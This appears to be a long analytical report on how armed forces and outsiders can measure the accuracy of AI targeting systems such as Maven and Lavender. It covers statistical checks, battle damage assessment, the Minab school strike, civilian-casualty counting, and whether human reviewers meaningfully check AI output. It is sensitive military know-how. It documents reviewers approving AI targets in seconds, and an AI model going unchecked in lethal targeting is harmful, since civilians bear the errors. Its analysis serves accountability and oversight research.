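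Random checks also take up analysts and sensors that units need for other work. At ten minutes each, 470 checks would take 78 hours, about two weeks' work for one analyst. If the analyst can't settle a case from the original image, a drone has to fly over the spot, and it can't search for new targets or protect troops meanwhile. Commanders may see little point in the checks when 465 of the 470 find nothing. Halving the width of the confidence interval would take roughly four times as many checks, or about 1,900.

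Some checks take less work. An owner can start by checking a sample of the flags, as Israeli officers reportedly did with the output of the Lavender system. In the example, checking a random 100 of the 400 unverified flags would estimate precision to within about 6 or 7 percentage points. Analysts can also sample more heavily from objects that the model almost flagged, as long as they record each object's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

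Old footage can be used to compare a model with human analysts without a new flight. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book on Project Maven, describes a drone strike that American forces were about to launch when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot the man. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. People can also watch footage in which the model found nothing and count what it missed.

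On a training range, the owner can know in advance where every target is. At Fort Liberty in North Carolina in 2020, an AI program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, and soldiers confirmed it, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). Range staff can list the locations of all such tanks and count the ones a model misses. From that count they can calculate the model's true recall, but only for that range and those tanks.

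Experts can still estimate whether a system was right when nobody can check. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients whose treatment determined whether anyone could observe a recovery. It uses ordinary accuracy scores for the cases with known outcomes and experts' guesses for the rest. An owner could do the same with the 100 flags that operators acted on without getting a verdict, keeping the two groups separate, as the paper does, so that nobody later mistakes a guess for a confirmed result.

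### Failures too rare to appear

A check of a few hundred objects can reveal common errors but will probably miss a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses. The chance that such a fault appears at least once in *n* uses is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 percent after 1,000 uses and about 95 percent after 3,000. The same arithmetic underlies the 3/*n* rule, which gives the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate after *n* uses without a mistake.

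Drug regulators use the 3/*n* rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance recommends this rule over calculating frequencies from the reports that doctors and patients submit voluntarily. Voluntary reports are a poor basis for a rate, whether they come from doctors, patients or soldiers, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported.

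The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no harm to ask how many patients took part, for how long, and how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. In the worked example, only 200 of the 600 flags got a verdict. If the owner learns of only one failure in three, it takes about 9,000 uses to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses.

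The rule is even less reliable in war because errors cluster. Units in the same area use the same model in the same weather against the same enemy, so a fault triggered by snow may not occur for nine months and then occur hundreds of times in a week. Suppose a system has worked without failure 3,000 times, in 30 operations with 100 uses each. If the uses were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.1 percent. But if conditions within each operation were so similar that a fault would have affected either all 100 uses or none, the owner would have only 30 independent observations, and the limit would be about 10 percent. The owner rarely knows where between these two figures the right limit lies.

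Testers can search for rare faults by choosing difficult inputs, but the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) wants to draw on data from early operational use and to build diagnostics into software to find problems sooner. Such diagnostics can detect a crash or a slow response, but they cannot detect that the model has mistaken a tank for a bush.

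### Published accuracy figures from the field

Much of the public evidence on how accurately military image recognition works in the field concerns Project Maven, the American programme that began in 2017 and led to the Maven Smart System. Journalists have supplied most of this evidence. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, notes that the project has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years.

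Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives the earliest figure, reporting that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy about a week into combat trials in the Middle East in December 2017. Kraus reports that in the same period special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and that more than half of its detections were wrong even after it had begun to help them.

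The two accounts may not contradict each other, because "accuracy" can mean several things. A detector that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also flags 100 other objects has a recall of 80 percent and a precision of 44 percent. Outsiders can't compare two percentages without knowing which measure each one refers to.

Later figures show how far performance can fall in a new environment. The Economist's review reports that models with success rates of 70 percent in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, because people there stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Manson put the Philippine figure at 30 percent or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent because the algorithms failed to recognise tanks or objects in snow. The team collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian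 column on the road to Kyiv, and had the vendors retrain the models. Scores then began to recover, but Manson did not say how far.

According to Manson, the Maven team at first had no measurement of human accuracy for comparison. In a later comparison, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, according to an early 2024 Bloomberg report relayed by the Kyiv Independent. But the soldiers could not have searched nearly as much territory as Maven.

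Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine, according to The Economist's review. Its precision depends on how many real targets are present. If it also finds one real vehicle per square kilometre, its precision is 1/11, or 9 percent. If the same software finds ten, its precision is 50 percent.

Owners can't count a model's errors from its confidence scores, because its confidence can be much higher than its accuracy. In 2021 the US Air Force tested an experimental program trained to recognise a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When testers gave it images of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence, according to Defense One's report *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Military Times later described the 25 percent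 as accuracy "in real conditions", but the original report describes a test.

More recent evidence is mostly qualitative. Manson reported in 2026 that an algorithm for recognising Chinese warships had impressed officials in a demonstration but that its accuracy remained disappointing. Even a splash of sea spray could interrupt tracking on a boat with only one camera. In a March podcast interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson added that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the autonomous drones the United States was developing. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that drones' recognition range has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat. A longer range gives operators more time but does not show how often the recognition is correct.

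These older figures are mainly evidence of how much accuracy a model can lose when it is used in a new place, and of how long the loss can last while vendors collect new images. None of them can be taken as the accuracy of a model in use at the end of 2026, because vendors have retrained or replaced the early models and image recognition has improved.

### What an owner can measure

Officials publish figures on speed more readily than on accuracy. In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in a speech that commanders who used to wait hours for satellite images now receive them within minutes, with targets already marked. Defense One's report on the speech, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), gives no figure for how many of those marks are correct. Ukraine's battlefield AI can detect Russian equipment in 2.2 seconds, according to UNITED24 Media's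 *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*. One reason for the difference may be that speed is much easier to measure, since a server can record how long a response took without anyone knowing whether it was correct.

The measures in the Department of Defense test manual include response time, the amount of work a system can handle, accuracy, precision, recall and how often the system performs unintended tasks. Testers can calculate all of these on a labelled set of test images. Once the system is in the field, the owner still gets the first two from logs, but the others require ground truth.

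The effect on a mission is harder to measure than the accuracy of an output, because it depends on a comparison with what people would have done without the software. A commander may know that a strike destroyed a bridge but not whether the staff would have found the bridge anyway. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) traces a similar difficulty in civilian work to the data, which come from the same decision system that people hope to improve. A force could give the software to randomly chosen units and compare their results with those of the other units, but in wartime, commanders may be unwilling to withhold a tool they believe in.

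| Outcome | Can the owner measure it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | Measurable | Servers log when the system is available. Devices without a connection may report late, and a destroyed drone may never report. |
| Latency | Measurable | Logs record the time between input and output. They do not show whether the output was right. |
| False alarms | Partly measurable | Follow-up reveals some wrong flags, mainly among those that operators acted on. A random check of the other flags can fill much of the gap. |
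| Misses | Not measurable from ordinary follow-up | Nobody checks objects that the system did not flag. Random checks allow an estimate, but they are expensive and imprecise when misses are few. |
| Effect on the mission | Partly measurable | The owner may know whether the mission succeeded, but needs a comparison with units that lack the system to judge how much it contributed. |
| Harm | Partly measurable | Units usually learn of their own casualties. Harm to civilians may go unreported, and investigators may be unable to tell whether the software contributed to it. |

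## What can be learned about the results of a strike?

Armed forces learn what a strike hit mainly through battle damage assessment, which is meant to help commanders decide whether to strike again. Its findings are therefore only partly suited to evaluating the software that proposed the target.

### How battle damage assessment works

American doctrine divides the assessment into three phases. In the first, analysts ask whether the weapon hit and what physical damage it did. In the second, they estimate how much function the target has lost and how long the enemy will need to restore it. In the third, they consider the wider target system, such as an air defence network or a fuel supply.

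Each phase of battle damage assessment requires more inference than the one before. For example, after an aircraft bombs the control building of a radar station, a satellite image might show a hole in the roof, which is enough to judge most of the physical damage. If the radar's signals have stopped, analysts may conclude that it no longer works, though the crew may have switched it off. Analysts then have to judge whether the enemy can still track aircraft in the region, perhaps with a second radar.

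Evidence of a strike's results comes from weapon cameras, drones, satellites, pilots' reports, intercepted messages and, more rarely, people on the ground. Cloud and smoke can hide a site for days, and the drones that could film it again are often assigned to finding the next target. According to American evaluations from around the time of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, there were too few trained analysts, and some assessment results did not reach the headquarters that needed them.

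Estimates of strike damage can be far off. At the end of NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, American officials estimated that it had destroyed about 120 Serbian tanks. NATO later put the number of successful strikes on tanks at 93, but Newsweek reported in 2000 that a US Air Force team searching the ground had found only 14 wrecks. Serbian forces had built decoys, which inflate estimates made from the air. They could also tow damaged tanks away, so a search on the ground would miss those tanks.

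Assessments can also be politically unwelcome. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which normally carries out the third phase, concluded in 2025 that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, contradicting President Trump's claim. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that press coverage of the finding angered the White House and that the agency's director later lost the post. Analysts who remember this may be slower to report that a strike failed.

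### Which findings can grade a model

If an image model labelled an object as a tank, a picture of the wreckage may confirm or refute the label. This first-phase finding is the best candidate for ground truth, at least for objects that remain recognisable after an explosion. Buildings are harder to verify because a collapsed barracks and a collapsed school can look alike from above. If a system proposed striking a house as a supposed command post, analysts need evidence of how it was used, such as radio traffic that stopped after the strike.

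Analysts could in principle use third-phase findings to evaluate a system that ranks targets by importance. But they can rarely attribute the effect on an air defence network to one ranking, because the weapon, the enemy's repairs and all the other strikes also affect the network.

Even a correct first-phase finding can mislead. If analysts check only whether the missile reached its coordinates, a precise hit on the wrong building counts as a success, and a model retrained on that record would learn to repeat the mistake. Someone therefore has to establish what the building was before it was hit, without relying on the file used to justify the strike. Proposals that nobody acted on get no damage assessment, so the selective labels problem applies here too.

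The finding must also be traced to the model's output, and that link is easy to lose. For example, a model flags a building, an analyst merges the flag with an older record, a planner moves the aim point and a crew carries out the strike. Another team then files the damage assessment under the target's number. None of these people needs to know which version of the model produced the flag, or whether a model was involved.

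A strike can be traced to the proposal behind it only if an identifier stays with the proposal through every step. If there are five handovers and each independently preserves the identifier 90 percent of the time, only about 59 percent of strikes (0.9⁵) remain traceable. Staff are most likely to drop the identifier, and to make mistakes, when they are in a hurry, so the traceable strikes may make the model look better than it is.

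### The Iran campaign

The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how little the public can infer from figures on strike volume. Kane and Chaudhry write that the initial tempo, about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion. The campaign's 13,000 strikes over 38 days average 342 a day. If 1 percent of them hit the wrong object, there were 130 mistakes, and if 0.1 percent did, there were 13. These volume figures do not help to decide which error rate is closer to the truth.

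Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Accounts conflict on what Claude did within Maven. Kane and Chaudhry say Claude generated and ranked targets, while a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News (*Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*) that Claude was used extensively but did not draw up target lists.

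Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a division of labour that might reconcile the two accounts: Claude quickly scans and summarises documents, while Maven suggests possible targets and helps staff rank them. If so, Claude's summaries could influence a target list that Claude did not write. According to Fox News (2026), the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" and said that humans made the final decisions, but this does not show what each tool contributed to any particular strike.

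### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and a neighbouring pharmacy in Minab, in southern Iran. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to AP (2026). Airwars (2026), a research group that documents civilian harm, has identified by name at least 157 people killed in the attack, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

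A preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible for a strike on a school in Iran, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in the Oman Observer. American forces were attacking an adjacent Iranian base that had once included the school building. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

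Several people or records could have revealed the mistake before the strike. Albergotti writes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that Iranian business listings included the school. According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the relevant computer systems did not exchange data. Cohen's sources say senior commanders bypassed database warnings about old intelligence for the sake of "expediency".

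Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two phases of the damage assessment within a week, and that the results indicated American responsibility. By early July, nobody had ordered the third phase, in which analysts would have reviewed all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. One source attributed this to "damage control". A US official disagreed, saying that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third phase. The official said the two could not run at the same time, but the first source said they could have.

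The investigators submitted a first draft of their report in April, according to members of Congress, and Central Command kept it. The official said the delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years. Cohen's sources also say that the command let only a few officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still planning strikes could have used it. If that is right, the command withheld lessons from the military's own staff as well as from the public.

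Public statements added little information. In May, a US admiral called the investigation "complex", saying the school stood on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026), but the preliminary findings placed it next to a base. In June, senators sought to withhold Secretary Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its report (ABC News, 2026). Lawmakers were still demanding the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Asked that month whether the findings would be released, Trump doubted that a conclusive report was possible.

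### What is known about AI's part in Minab

Most accounts from the spring of 2026 blamed people and old data. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models, data-processing programs or other technical means of gathering intelligence had caused the error. According to Futurism, officials told the newspaper it was "human error" regardless of what the investigation found. Central Command declined to tell The Washington Post (2026) whether AI had played a role.

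Albergotti's unnamed sources, also in March, blamed the people who compile target lists. They thought the compound had probably been on a list that the United States built over decades, whereas AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. Reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If anything had seemed odd, they could have asked for a software comparison of old and new satellite images, but Albergotti could not establish whether anyone did.

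Outsiders mostly agreed, though they had less evidence. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and had no inside knowledge, told Military Times that the strike looked like a targeting failure rather than an AI malfunction. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cited press reports that the attack did not necessarily involve the version of Maven that uses Claude. Amnesty International USA quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "a human made that final call, not Claude". He was arguing that the strike did not breach the company's terms of use, whether or not Claude had contributed to it.

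Human error does not exclude a role for AI. Maven could have ranked an outdated record highly, so that its output matched the database but misidentified the building. An owner who counts only software malfunctions would leave out such a case. A lack of AI may also have contributed, since Albergotti argues that a system able to take in more information might have found the school.

To distinguish these possibilities, investigators would need the database entry as it stood that morning, records of what Maven displayed and how it ranked the site, and the warnings that officers dismissed. The press accounts rely on descriptions from mostly anonymous sources, not on these records.

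### Losses on one's own side and harm to others

Armed forces usually learn much more about a strike when the victims are their own. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew. In April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Patriot's software used fixed rules instead of machine learning, but it also classified objects and proposed targets.

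A British board of inquiry investigated the first error and found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the criteria for that category were too broad. The Tornado's system for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

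The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also studied Patriot's performance. It pointed out that with 41,000 coalition sorties and some 60 Patriot units, units may have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Even a very low rate of misclassification was therefore likely to cause a death. This kind of analysis requires the number of uses as well as the number of errors, both of which investigators had in 2003.

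When a strike brings down an allied aircraft, investigators can also establish what was hit. Staff at its base know that it has not returned, its wreckage and radio records survive, and the allied government asks questions.

The first official account of an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 was wrong about the result. The drone crew had followed a car for about eight hours, believing it carried a bomb. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. No AI is known to have proposed the target.

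After a US drone strike killed Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul in August 2021, the military said it had stopped an imminent attack, and cited a second explosion as evidence that his car contained explosives. Investigators later thought a propane tank was the more likely cause of that explosion. New York Times reporters reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security cameras and interviews, and found that the supposed explosives were probably water containers. The Pentagon admitted the mistake a week after the Times published its findings. If an AI had chosen the target and been graded on the military's early assessment, the second explosion would have counted as confirmation that the choice was correct.

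Documents the newspaper obtained in 2023 showed that military analysts suspected civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and assessed within three hours that at least three children were dead. The first public account therefore omitted some of what the military knew. The Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of the law.

### Counting civilian deaths

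The counts for Minab show how figures change as the evidence improves.

| Source | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Governor of Minab, 28 February | 51 students | Early official count on the day |
| Iranian education ministry, 1 March | 149 students | Official count a day later |
| Iranian state media, relayed by Cohen | 182 (168 children and 14 adults) | Official count |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, 9 April | 156, including 120 students | Forensic examination, with DNA tests for many victims |
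| Airwars, updated 8 October | At least 157, including 123 children | Names matched across public sources |
| US military, as of June | No civilian harm officially admitted | Said the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the base |

Airwars rebuilt family trees from dozens of sources, which helps avoid counting anyone twice. It adds a name from a government official to its minimum count only after finding an independent source. One person known only by profession is counted only in the upper estimate, because the list may already include that person by name. The prosecutor's total includes a six-month-old fetus, which shows how counts can differ even when people agree about what happened. Airwars also started some of its checks from the prosecutor's list, so their similar totals are weaker confirmation than two independent counts would be.

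The gap is much larger for whole campaigns. The American-led coalition against Islamic State acknowledged about 1,400 civilian deaths from nearly 35,000 strikes in Iraq and Syria. Airwars's minimum estimate is more than 8,000.

Much of the difference between the coalition's and Airwars' counts of civilian deaths comes from method. The coalition's reviewers began with an allegation, compared it with strike logs and video, and accepted it if civilian deaths were more likely than not. They could reject a true report because it gave the wrong street or because the log was incomplete, and video from above rarely shows who is inside a building. Airwars begins with local reports and can include deaths that the military never hears of. However, local sources may exaggerate, mistake fighters for civilians or blame the wrong air force.

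Visits to strike sites can narrow the range. For a 2017 New York Times Magazine article, the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal surveyed 103 coalition strikes in three areas of northern Iraq. They found that one in five had killed civilians, while the coalition's own figures implied one in 157. The survey included strikes that nobody had complained about, much as a random check of unflagged objects finds what a detector missed. Because it covered only three areas, it may not represent the whole campaign.

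### The Department's civilian-harm offices

The Department had begun to build an organisation that could have closed part of this gap. Its August 2022 action plan listed 133 actions under 11 objectives. They included creating a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, assigning dedicated staff to the commands, and building a data platform on which every command would record incidents in a standard form. GAO's *Civilian Harm* (March 2024) found that the Department still had not decided what would count as an improvement.

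By February 2025, the Department had mostly carried out seven of the objectives and partly carried out the other four, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026). That month, the acting policy chief and the secretary of the army proposed abolishing or sharply reducing the centre. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the steering committee had already stopped meeting, the centre had lost many of its staff and leaders, and one command had given up most of its civilian-harm work by March 2025. In March 2026, Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report that the Department had cut its civilian-harm teams by 90 percent.

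The Army also stopped funding the data platform, which had been on track for first use on 1 October 2025. The centre needed the platform for three of the nine purposes the law assigns it. Without a shared database, investigators may miss patterns across units like the one in Kwik's drone example. The Army also stopped funding instructors for red teams, which challenge a plan from the point of view of the enemy or an outsider and help prevent targets from being misidentified.

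In May 2026, on the day the Inspector General's report came out, the top US commander for the Iran war said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026). The unfinished platform could not have verified these reports on its own, but it would have given investigators one place to compare them with strike records.

The law still requires the Department to run the centre and to have a policy on civilian casualties that covers causes, lessons and a public way to submit allegations. The DoD Inspector General concluded that the Department "may not comply" with that policy. The Joint Staff replied that the Department's components continued to meet their legal duties, and the policy chief rejected a recommendation to draw up a plan to ensure compliance.

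Critics outside the Department go further. Just Security concluded from the report that the Pentagon is violating federal law, and a former head of harm assessments at the centre told The Intercept that the report was a "whitewash". In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers wrote that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to comply with the law, as The Intercept (2026) reported in August.

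The cuts also have military drawbacks. Officials at the Joint Staff and the commands told the Inspector General that misidentified targets waste munitions and take up the time of staff who have to respond to the harm. The offices affected by the cuts could also have told the owner of a targeting system when one of its proposals was wrong.

### What outsiders can establish

Journalists and researchers can now establish a great deal about a strike's visible results. Satellite images taken over several years can show when a wall or entrance was built. Fragments and video can identify the weapon, which narrows down who fired it. Relatives, doctors and burial records can supply victims' names. By July, AP had used such material to reconstruct the Minab attack, while the Pentagon had not published its findings.

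This evidence is limited because access to the site usually depends on the government in control, which may want a higher or lower casualty count. Officials can also cast doubt on real images. Cohen reports that Trump suggested, without offering evidence, that imagery of American missile fragments in Minab might be "AI generated". It therefore helps investigators to keep original files and look for several independent pictures of the same object.

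The results of a strike don't show who or what chose the coordinates. A missile flies to them the same way whether an analyst entered them years earlier or a model proposed them that morning. The proof is in target databases, Maven's logs and the approving officers' records, all of which the military controls.

Outsiders therefore depend on leaks to learn about AI's role. People who leak often have an interest in the answer, as a source close to the vendor clearly does, so an account is more convincing when people with different interests confirm it. For Minab, the outdated intelligence has this kind of support, since Central Command's critics and the officials who briefed The New York Times both described it, and Trump acknowledged that it was possible. By July, no similarly supported account had emerged of what Maven showed the officers who approved the target.

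## Do records show whether people check the AI's output?

Software can easily record what a reviewer clicks, but a click is weak evidence that the reviewer exercised judgment. Even with every log from the Maven Smart System, an investigator might be unable to tell whether an officer examined a target or merely approved it. Armed forces rely heavily on that officer to catch the software's mistakes, and Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

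### What the software can record

A decision-support system can log when a proposal appeared, how long the reviewer had it open, which evidence they opened, what they edited, and whether they approved or rejected it. If it also stores the model version and a copy of the screen, an investigator can reconstruct much of what the reviewer saw.

Most of these records have several possible explanations. A reviewer who approves a target in 15 seconds may have ignored the evidence, or may have studied the same building for an hour the day before. Someone who takes ten minutes may be reading carefully or talking on the phone. An edit shows some engagement, but a planner can move an aim point by 20 metres without checking whether the building is a barracks.

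A reviewer gains little from opening the evidence if the evidence is poor. In December 2024, a Washington Post investigation described software that Israeli soldiers used to estimate how many people remained in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software relied on the number of phones connected to a nearby cell tower and showed a green light if a building's estimated occupancy was 25 percent or less. It did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. A log could show that a reviewer had looked at the green light, but the reviewer could not have detected these errors from the light.

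Logs are better for setting an upper limit on how much effort a reviewer made. If a target file contains two minutes of video and the reviewer approved it after 20 seconds, the reviewer did not watch the whole video at normal speed during that review. Staff numbers also limit how long reviewers can spend on each target. One person could review 1,000 targets, roughly the number from the first day of the Iran campaign, in under six hours at 20 seconds each, but spending ten minutes on each would take 21 people a full eight-hour shift.

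### Why a high approval rate proves little

In an invented example, two units each review 1,000 proposals and approve 970. Unit A has a model that is right 97 percent of the time and a careful reviewer, who catches 27 of the model's 30 errors and mistakenly rejects 3 good proposals. Unit B has a model that is right 80 percent of the time and a reviewer who approves 97 percent of proposals, whether they are right or wrong.

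| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals | 970 | 800 |
| Wrong proposals | 30 | 200 |
| Approved | 970 | 970 |
| Rejected | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong proposals approved | 3 | 194 |

The two units have the same approval rate, but Unit B approves about 65 times as many wrong targets. Let *q* be the share of proposals that are correct, *a* the share of correct proposals that the reviewer approves, and *c* the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects. The approval rate is *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*). The owner can get the approval rate from the log, but not *q*, *a* or *c*.

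A change in the approval rate is just as hard to interpret. If approvals rise from 90 to 97 percent after an update, the model may have improved, or the reviewers may have grown tired or started to trust it too much.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

An exercise can tell the two units apart. If instructors insert 50 proposals that they know to be wrong, Unit A's reviewer will catch about 45 and Unit B's about 2. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, because the 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 78 to 97 percent for Unit A's reviewer and from about 0.5 to 14 percent for Unit B's. Instructors would need more wrong proposals to detect a smaller difference, about 200 per reviewer to reliably distinguish a 90 percent catch rate from an 80 percent one. They also have to include correct proposals, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

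Instructors can plant errors in old files during training because nobody fires at the targets. They can change a coordinate or replace a recent satellite image with an outdated one, then show the reviewers what they missed. The Department of Defense test manual is compatible with such exercises. It calls for testers to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, and it provides for erroneous inputs in test data and simulation of rare and dangerous conditions.

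Exercises may make reviewers look more careful than they are, because people tend to concentrate harder when they know they are being tested. The frequency of errors also matters. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more over-reliance errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Hiding 50 errors among 1,000 proposals is therefore more realistic than hiding them among 100, but it takes far longer.

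The same test is hazardous in live operations. Unit B's reviewer would approve about 48 of the 50 false targets, and even Unit A's would approve about 5. The software could cancel the approved targets, but an officer might already have copied the coordinates into another list or read them out over the radio. Reviewers who know about the test might also dismiss a real warning as a fake one. Airports insert images of fictitious weapons into live X-ray scans of luggage, but the scanner can reveal a fake immediately, and missing one harms nobody.

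One safer way to check reviewers during operations is to have a second analyst re-examine a random sample of approved targets without knowing the first decision. Another is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Both methods take time, and the second analyst may rely on the same faulty intelligence as the first.

### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known dispute about human review concerns Lavender, a program the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Abraham (2024) drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers for *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine. The officers said the program rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

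One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He checked only that the target was male, since the militant groups had no women in their military wings. He said he added nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval".

The reported error rate comes from a check made about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff manually reviewed several hundred randomly selected targets and found that Lavender had correctly identified links to Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then gave sweeping approval for its use, according to Abraham. A sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but the result applies only to the rating threshold in use at the time. The same officer said the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it ran short of targets, and that broader definitions of a Hamas operative brought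 in police and civil defence workers. The error rate in those periods was probably higher than 10 percent.

Checking a target's sex could catch few of these errors. The officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and the check could not catch those. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. A reviewer who rejects only the women approves 980 targets, of which 80 are wrong. The logged approval rate is 98 percent, but the check has reduced the error rate only from 10 to about 8 percent.

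The Israeli military rejects this account. *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) quotes an April 2024 statement in which the military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. In a longer statement, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence and says it cannot be the sole basis for choosing a target. The IDF says an analyst must identify each target, an intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike. The military updated this statement in October 2026, but it still gives no figures on review times or rejections. It describes the rules, whereas the officers allege that people did not apply such checks in the first weeks of the war.

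The Washington Post investigation, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, supports parts of both accounts. It reported that reviews of targets from Lavender and Gospel, which suggests buildings and other sites, took between three minutes and five hours. But it also reported that the military had cut the human-derived intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction, and another person said that at times the only check was that the target was male. Both investigations relied largely on anonymous sources, some of whom may have spoken to both, so the second is not fully independent confirmation of the first.

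Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation and call the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". They may be right about the typical review, but the investigation also contains evidence of cases with almost no checking.

Staff numbers do not show whether people checked the output either. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the targeting centre early in the war, according to the Post. If each had spent eight hours a day on reviews, they could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 people in about 15 days. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that Lavender's list could have been a useful starting point if the military had employed enough analysts to investigate every person on it.

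Records that could help settle the dispute may exist. The Post reported that an analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, and a log of those clicks would show how often analysts looked. No such log is public. Even senior commanders could not tell from the reports they received whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, so more review time would not have solved every problem.

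### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. Researchers can measure it directly in experiments, because they know the right answers and choose when the system gives wrong advice.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a national security setting, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they identified ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They were told that the recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that this adviser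 was either extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated probability of a change was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introduction to AI could make them rely on it more, but the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right.

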